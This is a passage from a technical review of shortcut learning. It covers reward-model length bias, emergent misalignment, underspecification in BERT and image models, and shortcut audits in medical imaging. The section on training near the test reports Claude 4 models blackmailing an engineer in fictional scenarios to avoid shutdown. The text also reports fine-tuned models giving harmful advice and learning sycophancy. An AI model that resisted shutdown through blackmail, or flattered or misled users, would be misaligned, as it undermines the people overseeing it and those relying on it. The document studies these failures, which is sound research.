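where *R* is the score that the reward model should learn. Training on these choices is classification with two labels, and the difference in scores is the margin. If an easy cue already produces a large difference between preferred and rejected answers, the gradient for learning anything else should shrink, as it does in an image classifier.

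Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons the more accurate answer is always also the longer one. A reward for accuracy and a reward for length then explain the choices equally well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions fit the same preference data, and that a larger sample does not solve the problem.

The policy can then magnify a small error in the reward. Training normally includes a penalty, with strength *β*, for moving away from the starting model. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

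(probability under the starting model) × e^(*R*/*β*).

If two answers are equally good and equally likely before training, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.2 higher, then with *β* = 0.05 the longer answer becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the other, and the policy chooses it 98% of the time. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce different policies, because the policy depends on the sizes of the score differences as well as their signs.

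Even a reward that is always correct does not fully determine a model's behaviour, because it covers only the prompts used in training. The model's behaviour on other prompts depends partly on what it learned before. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications of how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values, depending on which specification they had read about.

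### A shortcut in the prompt

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated Lovering and colleagues' supervised experiments with a reward in place of labels. They added short prefixes to the openings of film reviews, carrying a target feature, a shortcut feature, both or neither. GPT-2 then continued each review. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for positive text when the target feature was present, and the negative of that score when it was absent. The best policy was therefore to write positive text when the target was present and negative text otherwise.

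They trained GPT-2 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes better-than-expected answers more likely while limiting how much each update changes the model. The training set had 24,576 prompts. As in the supervised design, it contained "both", "neither" and "shortcut only" prompts, and "target only" prompts appeared only in testing.

The table uses the same ratio of description lengths as the supervised experiments. The target is relatively easier to extract in lower rows. The last column gives the counter-example rate at which the policy earned a high reward on new "shortcut only" prompts.

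| Target feature | Shortcut feature | Target, bits | Shortcut, bits | Ratio | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening dash | 907 | 171 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" after the rating | 207 | 117 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" at the start | 174 | 113 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Dollar sign, placed after any hash sign | Hash sign | 127 | 169 | 1.33 | None |
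| Dollar sign, placed before any hash sign | Hash sign | 107 | 169 | 1.58 | None |
| Opening dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 159 | 897 | 5.64 | None |

The policy needed about 250 counter-examples to stop relying on the word "A", about 1,200 for "review" and about 12,300 for the opening dash. Without counter-examples, its average reward on prompts that separated the two features rose with the ratio. Both results match the supervised pattern. However, there are only six tasks, and the ratios for the film and rating tasks, 0.65 and 0.57, each have a standard deviation of 0.05, so their order is uncertain.

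The rate of 0.5 for the hardest task probably overstates what the policy learned. At that rate, half the prompts are counter-examples and another quarter have neither feature, so a policy that always writes negative text is right on 75% of all prompts. Cruz and colleagues saw the reward on "both" prompts drop sharply in this task and suggest the policy learned to act as if the target were never present. Such a policy does well on "shortcut only" prompts without detecting the target.

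Results on "target only" prompts were mixed. The reward rose with the counter-example rate in the rating task, and it was high even without counter-examples when the target was the opening dash. In most of the other tasks, counter-examples did not teach the policy what to do when the target appeared alone. The training data do not determine this behavior, because a policy that writes positive text only when both features are present gets the full reward on every training prompt, even though it fails when the shortcut is missing.

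Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which the policy did not earn a high reward on "neither" prompts, reasoning that developers normally keep only models that improve with training. This rule removes a policy that always writes positive text but keeps one that always writes negative text. The reported pattern therefore applies to runs selected by a somewhat asymmetric rule.

Results were similar with a larger GPT-2, with a task based on toxic text, and with a small transformer trained from scratch to write rising or falling sequences of digits. In the digit task, a counter-example rate of 0.1 was enough for a reward above 0.9 out of 1 when the two features were about equally extractable. When the target was a match between the first and last digits, with a ratio of 0.29, the policy never earned a high reward on prompts that separated the features at a counter-example rate of 0.1. Rewards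 also varied more than in the supervised experiments, and the policies had more trouble with "target only" prompts.

### Copying good answers or comparing them with bad ones

Some methods learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a good or bad label for each answer. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the model to imitate the good answers and does not use the bad ones.

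Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared the three methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights. They built nine datasets in which an irrelevant or restrictive pattern marked the preferred answers in either 10% or 90% of the training data. In one, the preferred answers contained a date the question did not call for. The table shows average accuracy over the three models, at 10% and then at 90%.

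| Task | Pattern in the preferred answers | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | Certain common words | 55.1%, 56.7% | 77.5%, 78.1% | 80.2%, 80.7% |
| Arithmetic problems | Result always from 1 to 5 | 53.8%, 64.3% | 78.7%, 77.9% | 80.0%, 75.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Certain common words | 46.6%, 46.9% | 30.5%, 30.7% | 31.1%, 30.6% |
| Questions about a passage | A date | 39.9%, 42.3% | 31.1%, 30.2% | 30.4%, 31.7% |
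| Questions about a passage | Found late in the passage | 43.9%, 32.0% | 30.5%, 30.1% | 30.2%, 29.0% |
| Questions about a passage | Always "no answer" | 46.5%, 10.8% | 30.9%, 28.4% | 30.7%, 20.0% |
| Writing under constraints | Vocabulary of three words | 38.5%, 32.9% | 40.1%, 37.1% | 38.4%, 39.9% |

The table omits two other writing tasks because nearly all their scores were close to zero. Preference methods were more accurate at arithmetic, and supervised fine-tuning was usually more accurate on passages. But the pattern's effect is the change in accuracy from 10% to 90%, and most of these changes are small. Measuring accuracy could also miss some of the harm, since an answer with a needless date can still be correct.

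The largest change came when the preferred response was always "no answer". Scores fell by 36 points with supervised fine-tuning, 11 with KTO and 2.5 with DPO. A model that copies such data faithfully will decline to answer, so this result hardly tests whether models learn a shortcut instead of the target. The KTO figure is an average, and the drop varied widely between models. The model with 8 billion weights fell from 29.7% to 6.9%, while the one with 70 billion fell only from 34.1% to 31.2%.

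DPO may look robust partly because it changed the models less. It made one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.000003, while supervised fine-tuning made three passes at 0.00002. DPO's accuracy on passages stayed between 28% and 31% whatever the training data contained, which is what light training would produce. So the experiment doesn't show that learning from comparisons protects a model against shortcuts.

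### Answer length and its substitutes

The best-known shortcut in reward models is the length of the answer. Longer answers often contain more information, but a reward model that relies too heavily on length will favour padding. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, separated length from correctness using school maths problems. For each problem, they collected a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had a language model expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution was short or expanded.

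All five reward models in the study departed from this standard. An older one, built on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but usually preferred the correct solution when it was longer. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose a short wrong solution over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

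The direction of the bias thus depends on the training data. Language models also do not always rely on length. The RoBERTa models of Warstadt and colleagues mostly relied on grammatical features instead. Correctness and helpfulness are probably much harder to extract than grammar, which would make a reward model more likely to rely on length.

Preference data contain many other surface cues. *UNMASK* automatically searches for such cues in RewardBench2, a set of human preferences that researchers use to test reward models. In the benchmark's Focus section, length and formatting dominated, and nine of the ten strongest cues were not words. In the safety section, the strongest cue was an apologetic refusal. The odds of the associated label were 161 times as high with such wording as without it, and the cue always predicted the label correctly in this sample.

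A model trained on data like these could learn the wording of a refusal without learning which requests are dangerous. It could also tie refusal to particular words in the request, which may be why the small safety classifiers of Alderete and colleagues flagged so many harmless prompts. But the search covered only the data, not what a model learns from them.

Removing one cue can also shift a policy towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for length:

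reward = (reward model's score) − *λ* × (number of tokens)/100.

Raising the penalty weight *λ* from 0 to 8 shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have thought the penalty had worked. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels.

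A length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they add words, and reward models tend to score them lower anyway. When Fein and colleagues added an expression of uncertainty before correct answers, the accuracy of the five reward models dropped by an average of 22.6%. A length penalty might also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and replies siding with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. However, the Llama model showed no significant change in flattery.

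### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Jan Betley and co-authors discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code and the models gave harmful replies to remarks such as "I am bored". Other researchers have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

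Simplicity bias is a possible explanation. The rule "give harmful advice" fits a set of risky financial answers as well as "give harmful advice about money" does, and it has one fewer condition. If the data contain no good answers on other subjects, nothing in them contradicts the broad rule. A paper by Anna Soligo and co-authors supports this view. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), that paper found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, judging by measures of efficiency and stability.

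In a June 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training. A narrow solution would show up as a run that fitted the financial data at least as well as another run but was much better aligned elsewhere. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the largest such advantage was 1.5 points on a 100-point alignment scale. Training loss and alignment scores had a correlation of 0.84, so the runs that fitted the financial data better also tended to be more misaligned.

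We would expect this if the broad solution were the easier one, but the search was limited. The different schedules ended with similar losses, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have reached the same solution. Another of their results suggests that forgetting plays a part. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from an online forum, and even the answers with the most votes caused some broad misalignment, though those with the fewest caused more. Learning a rule such as "give harmful advice" does not easily explain why good answers would cause misalignment.

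Li, Dai and colleagues (August 2026) proposed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. They measured how far 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations lay from the centre of the fine-tuning prompts in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, and each comes from the layer where it was strongest, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

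The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code without changing its content, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Models trained on the code versions became less misaligned than those trained on the advice versions, and format made an average difference of 52.5%. The internal changes differed between datasets too. In one model, removing the misalignment direction found with medical advice cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the one found with insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

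These findings are evidence against a single rule that applies everywhere, but simplicity may still play a role. Spectral bias favours changes that vary slowly across inputs, and such a change would affect prompts near the fine-tuning data more than distant ones. There may therefore be solutions between the narrow one and the broad one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently.

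Answer length can distort these experiments too. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round did misalign the model, and most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared.

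### Training on cases that resemble the test

Good behaviour can also generalise less than developers want. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct this. The researchers generated about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, each with a response in which the model did not take the unethical option. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these lowered its rate of misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%.

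Responses that explained the ethical reasons for the decision worked better, lowering the rate to about 3%, or 1% with more data. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

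A different dataset, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, generalised better. Training on only 3 million tokens of this data matched the best result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on the audits.

A shortcut could explain part of this. A model can behave well in the test-like scenarios either by recognising that kind of scenario or by learning a principle that also applies elsewhere. Recognising the scenario would improve the test score without changing the audit results. This shortcut would not help with the advice data, where the user makes the decision and the model has no tempting action to refuse.

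The quality of the responses had a large effect on misalignment that this account does not predict. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the misalignment rate after training was 19% instead of about 1%. The scenarios were just as easy to recognise, so the content of the responses must also have shaped what the model learned.

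Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured how extractable the competing features were. A direct test would estimate, before fine-tuning, how many bits the model needs to detect a test-like scenario and how many it needs to detect a breach of ethics. It would then check whether the difference predicts how the training generalises. Without such a test, simplicity bias remains one of several plausible explanations for both sets of results.

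### When simplicity corrects the feedback

Simplicity bias can help when the feedback contains errors. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) argues that if people's judgements are mostly right, the simplest rule that fits them may be the behaviour they intended, and a model that prefers simple rules will ignore the mistakes. As evidence, it cites a 2023 study by Collin Burns and colleagues in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's errors. Extra training on unlabelled data about the task's subject, which should make the right concept easier to extract, improved the result.

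The compression account limits the argument. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons favour the wrong answer. If the errors are random, encoding the actual choices using the intended rule still takes about 0.47 bits per comparison, or 4,690 bits in all. Memorising the errors would take at least as many bits as it saved, so the intended rule alone gives the shortest description.

Suppose that all 1,000 errors occur where the wrong answer flatters the user. A model that detects flattery can predict every choice and save all 4,690 bits. If describing flattery takes fewer extra bits than that, the model that rewards it has the shorter total description. More feedback of the same kind increases the saving and so favors that model even more.

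Harris and colleagues also distinguish scattered mistakes from systematic ones, and give sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, as an example of an error that models will learn. In one experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. It received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for accepting one. If the rewards for accepting are evenly distributed over that range, both responses earn the same reward on average. The model accepted 47.4% of wrong answers before training and 47.9% afterwards. Adding two digits is presumably easy for such a model, but the reward did not favor using that ability, and a bonus for varied outputs may also have kept the acceptance rate near 50%.

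Anthropic's own feedback had a systematic error of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected training responses with the preference model that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning than when they used a prompted language model. They believe the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how to behave in those scenarios.

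## How to tell which feature a model relies on

Testing a model on held-out data from the training source can't show whether it uses a shortcut. The invented background classifier got 95% of the matched bird photographs right, and a classifier that used only the bird could get the same score, with its errors spread evenly over all the images. The two would then disagree on about 95 of every 1,000 images. Comparing their answers image by image would show that they work differently, but not which one uses the background.

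### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from cases where the shortcut improves the held-out score, such as a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information that is not in the photograph, so the most accurate model has to use them. In an underspecified problem, a model that used the target feature instead of the shortcut would score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favors it.

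"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" illustrates the problem with a simple epidemic model. In the model, *β* is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and *D* is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so they determine only that difference. For example, *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give a rate of 0.2 per day. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second less than 5%.

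D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in neural networks by training the same network many times and changing only the random seed, which sets choices such as the starting weights. They then compared the models on stress tests, which check for a particular behaviour that held-out accuracy does not measure.

| Models | Held-out score | Stress test | Score on the stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
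| 50 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet | 75.9%, standard deviation 0.1 | Heavily pixelated images | 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 |
| 30 fine-tunings of a larger pretrained image network | 86.2%, standard deviation 0.1 | Images with altered contrast | 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 |
| 100 BERTs that rate how similar two sentences are | 0.87 to 0.90 | Gender stereotypes about jobs | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 100 BERTs that work out what a pronoun refers to | 96.0% to 96.5% | Gender stereotypes about jobs | 0.26 to 0.51 |

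The stereotype test on sentence similarity measured whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking". It repeated this for many jobs and correlated the difference between the two similarity ratings with the share of women in each job in the United States. A model that ignored gender would have a correlation near zero. The models' held-out scores were only weakly related to their reliance on stereotypes, with rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08, so choosing the model with the best score would not have reliably avoided the shortcut.

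### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for judging entailment. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers tested all 100 models on HANS, where word overlap and two related shortcuts give the wrong answer half the time.

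| Test | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out pairs | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, pairs where word overlap misleads | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – extra phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| HANS, pairs where the subsequence shortcut misleads | 1% | 5% | 14% |
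| HANS, pairs where the constituent shortcut misleads | 3% | 13% | 24% |

These differences are too large to be explained by the size of the test set. With 1,000 pairs in a category and an accuracy of 19%, sampling error would give a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, but the standard deviation for swapped subjects and objects was 17 points. BERT's 16% on misleading overlap pairs in the original HANS study is well within the range from 5% to 55%. If two architectures or training methods are compared using one run of each, a difference between them could therefore easily be due to chance.

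Differences in ordinary test scores, by contrast, can be mostly noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on MRPC, another task with pairs of sentences. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09% better than average on the test set.

The results on HANS show that simplicity bias does not always determine which feature a model uses. All 100 models failed on passive sentences, but their success on swapped subjects and objects depended on the random seed. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many solutions that the network is equally likely to learn. In the slab experiments of Shah and colleagues, different networks also relied on different features when all the features were equally simple. For some kinds of sentence, a grammatical rule may be only slightly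 harder for BERT to learn than an overlap rule, so small random differences in training could determine which one it learns.

### What each kind of test needs

Researchers have several ways to look for a shortcut, and each requires different information.

| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge set | A suspected shortcut and new examples where it fails | Shortcuts nobody suspected |
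| Counterfactual edit | A way to change the shortcut without changing the right answer | Shortcuts nobody suspected, or that are hard to edit |
| Group gap | Labels for the groups and enough examples of each | Shortcuts that don't match the labelled groups |
| Probe | Labels for the feature and access to the model's representations | Whether the model uses the feature |
| Analysis of the weights | Access to the weights and a way to interpret them | Features the method cannot name or represent |

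Counterfactual edits let researchers compare a model's results on two versions of the same example, as the stereotype test did with "woman" and "man". Harder examples are therefore less likely to explain a difference than they are with a challenge set. An edit can still change more than intended, for instance by making a sentence sound odd. The randomisation test that Shah and colleagues used on digits and vehicles is similar, but it shuffles a feature across the whole test set.

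Accuracy gaps between groups can be unreliable when a group is small. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier of skin conditions ten times and compared the models' accuracy on different skin types. For one skin type with 109 images, chance could easily explain the variation between models. For another with 798 images, chance was a less likely explanation (*p* = 0.03).

Comparing the weights of several models can separate those that use different features. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and co-authors on the 100 fine-tuned BERTs. Models that did relatively well on misleading overlap pairs lay in one low-loss region of weight space, and models that relied on overlap lay in another. This method requires more than one model, as well as a challenge set to find out which region contains which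 kind of model.

### Finding shortcuts in a classifier's weights

Some methods look for shortcuts in a model's errors, for example by collecting words that often describe misclassified images. They need a validation set that contains exceptions to the shortcut. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called BEE that does not need exceptions. It uses a pretrained model such as CLIP, which turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in the same space. An image of a fire truck and the words "fire truck" get similar embeddings.

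1. **Collect candidate concepts.** A captioning model describes the training images, and a second program extracts key phrases from the captions. For text data, the phrases come directly from the text.
2. **Remove concepts that belong to a class.** A language model and a dictionary of word relations delete terms such as "pelican" when the task is to classify birds. The remaining concepts, such as "lake", should not be needed to define any class.
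3. **Train a linear classifier on the embeddings.** Each class has a list of weights, which starts as the embedding of the class name. The pretrained model stays fixed. During training, the weights move towards whatever helps to predict the class, including shortcuts.
4. **Score each concept.** If *w_k* is the final weight list for class *k* and *e* is the concept's embedding, the score is *w_k* · *e* minus the lowest value of *w_j* · *e* for any class *j*.
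5. **Choose a cut-off.** BEE sorts the scores from highest to lowest, smooths them and draws a straight line from the first to the last. It keeps the concepts that come before the point where the curve falls furthest below the line.

Suppose "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 to the fire-truck weights and 0.05 to those of the least similar class, so it scores 0.25. "Street" has similarities of 0.20 and 0.15 and scores only 0.05, because it fits every class about equally well. Since the score uses the weights' position after training, not how far they moved, a concept could score highly because CLIP already placed it close to the class name. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally separate shortcuts in the fine-tuning data from those in the pretrained model, although they think most come from the data.

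The researchers used a counterfactual comparison to test three of the concepts BEE found for ImageNet. They made 1,000 pictures for each prompt with an image generator and checked by hand that the pictures matched the prompts.

| Animal in the picture | Added concept | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Wrong class linked to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
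| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

None of the pictures contained the wrong class, yet the classifier often chose the one BEE had predicted. Distraction by an extra object could lower accuracy but would not explain that pattern. Networks trained on ImageNet independently of CLIP also did worse. With firemen in the picture, a ResNet-50's accuracy on peafowl fell from 100% to 30.1%, and a more modern transformer's fell to 81.5%. The size of the effect also depends on the pictures. When Păduraru and colleagues used a different image generator to make 20 pictures of a peafowl and a firefighter, the CLIP classifier got half of them right, though all its errors were "fire truck".

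BEE also found a shortcut in a classifier that labeled written chest X-ray reports by whether they described any disease. The phrase "chest examination" was linked to the answer "no finding", because reports on healthy patients often say that the examination showed no problems. Adding the phrase to every report lowered the classifier's detection rate for disease reports by 2.2%. This effect is much smaller than those on ImageNet, but in medicine it means more missed diagnoses.

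On Waterbirds, BEE listed the expected backgrounds, including "forest" and "bamboo" for landbirds and "lake" for waterbirds. The results for CivilComments are harder to interpret. The paper's examples for offensive comments include "troll" and "hate", which may be real signs of abuse. They include none of the identity words that other researchers have found to be shortcuts.

BEE can only find concepts that appear in the captions or texts and that the pretrained model represents. Păduraru and colleagues warn that pixel-level cues may disappear from the embeddings. BEE would therefore probably miss a faint noise pattern left by a particular scanner.

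### Measuring the overlap between shortcut and task

Singh, who argued that a shortcut does more harm when a model encodes it in a direction close to the label's, measured this closeness in Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. At ten points during fine-tuning, Singh trained two linear probes on every layer, one for the task label and one for the shortcut. Each probe has a list of weights that points in some direction in the representation space. The measure, which Singh calls entanglement, is

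entanglement = |*w*(label) · *w*(shortcut)| / (‖*w*(label)‖ ‖*w*(shortcut)‖).

The measure is 0 when the two directions are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. If the directions nearly line up, a change in the shortcut also moves the representation along the direction that separates the labels.

The table compares this measure with the gap in accuracy between a test set where the shortcut always works and one where it is absent or uninformative. In all cases the shortcut matched the label in 99% of the training data. The entanglement values are approximate ranges for the deeper layers during training.

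| Shortcut | Llama, gap | Llama, entanglement | Gemma, gap | Gemma, entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters in film reviews | 51 points | 0.26 to 0.28 | 39 points | 0.31 to 0.34 |
| Speaker prefix in film reviews | 30 points | 0.09 to 0.15 | 15 points | 0.08 to 0.14 |
| Word overlap in MNLI | 15 points | 0.10 to 0.15 | 14 points | 0.06 to 0.11 |

Capital letters produced both the largest gaps and the highest entanglement, which supports Singh's proposal. But the measure does not distinguish the other two shortcuts. Singh considers the speaker prefix fairly harmless, yet on Llama it produced a gap twice as large as word overlap did, at a similar level of entanglement. For capital letters, Gemma had higher entanglement than Llama but a smaller gap. Even the highest entanglement value, 0.34, corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees, so the directions were never close to parallel.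 With results from only three shortcuts and two models, the measure is better used to help decide when to run a counterfactual test than to replace one.

### Recognising the scanner instead of the disease

Medical images often carry traces of the machine that made them. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) compared four scanners of the same model, which use laser pulses to make tissue emit sound waves. They found that the scanners differed in noise, laser energy and sensor condition. They then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, which narrows the leg arteries, on scans of 295 people from two of these machines.

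The researchers first tried to remove traces of the scanner by correcting the images for broken sensors, noise and other artefacts. A network could still identify the scanner perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. AUROC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and 0.5 is chance. Even a 3 by 3 millimetre patch at a single wavelength gave 0.74. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUROC of about 0.77 from the full image. The scanner is therefore easier to extract than the disease, so it is a likely shortcut if it also predicts the diagnosis.

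Bender and colleagues controlled how often the scanner matched the diagnosis by choosing which patients to include. If healthy and ill patients are equally common and the two scanners are used equally often, a correlation of 0.5 means that the scanner matches the diagnosis for 75% of patients. A model trained at this correlation did well on test data where the correlation was the same or stronger, but its AUROC fell steadily as the test correlation weakened and then reversed. It tended to call patients ill if their scan came from one machine and healthy if it came from the other. This bias was visible even at a training correlation of 0.25, where the scanner matches the diagnosis for only 62.5% of patients. When the scanner always matched the diagnosis in training, the models relied on it completely.

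When the correlation was zero, the models treated images from the two scanners about equally, although their early layers still contained a lot of information about the scanner. A probe on those layers would therefore have wrongly indicated that the models relied on this information. Group gaps gave the right answer, but measuring them required a record of which scanner had produced each image.

A hospital could easily create such a correlation by scanning most of its patients with one machine and most of its healthy volunteers with another. Having equal numbers of ill and healthy people in the whole dataset does not prevent this, because the proportion of ill people also has to be the same for each machine. The two scanners were different versions of the same model, so the bias might be weaker for identical machines. Scans from one machine can also change over time as its sensors wear out.

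### Auditing the data before training

A dataset audit looks for possible shortcuts before anyone trains the diagnostic model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, an audit tool developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. G-AUDIT calculates two numbers for each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the image.

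**Utility** measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is based on mutual information, *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*A*), which is the uncertainty about the label *Y* minus the uncertainty left once the attribute *A* is known. **Detectability** measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image or text. An attribute is a possible shortcut only if both its utility and its detectability are high. The two measures are much like the predictivity and availability of Hermann and colleagues.

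Signs of disease could inflate detectability. For example, if most cancer images came from one year, a network could partly guess the year by recognising cancer. To prevent this when the label affects what the image shows, G-AUDIT trains separate networks on the benign and malignant images, so that differences between the two cannot help predict the attribute.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions.

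| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. The network could infer the original dimensions even after the researchers had resized every image to the same shape. An audit of only age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three largest risks.

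If the attribute and the label each had two equally common values, a utility of 0.05 would mean that they matched in about 63% of cases. This is close to the level at which Bender and colleagues' models began to show bias, though the comparison is rough because the skin attributes have many values. To estimate the possible harm directly, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, fully visible marker with the same utility to the images and trained a classifier on them. When they reversed the link between marker and diagnosis in the test images, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This drop is close to a worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect and their link to the diagnosis rarely reverses completely.

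The tool also works on text and tables. One task was to recognise language that stigmatises patients in 5,201 passages from medical records. For two of the three kinds of language, clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. In records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements, such as temperature.

*Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, compared the method's predictions with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models and found that it reliably identified nearly invisible artefacts that caused bias. But an audit measures the risk in a dataset, and a particular model may not use the attribute that was flagged. An audit also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate medical sign. Ventilator use was highly detectable in the intensive-care data, for example, but it can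 reflect how ill a patient is, so doctors have to judge which attributes a model should be allowed to use. An audit also covers only attributes that someone has recorded, so G-AUDIT could not have flagged ink marks if nobody had noted which images contained them.

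## Methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts

A developer who finds that a model relies on a shortcut can change the training data or the loss, retrain the output layer, train several models that must use different features, or edit the weights after fine-tuning. Almost all of these methods need some examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. They differ in how many of these examples they need and whether someone has to label them.

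### Adding counter-examples

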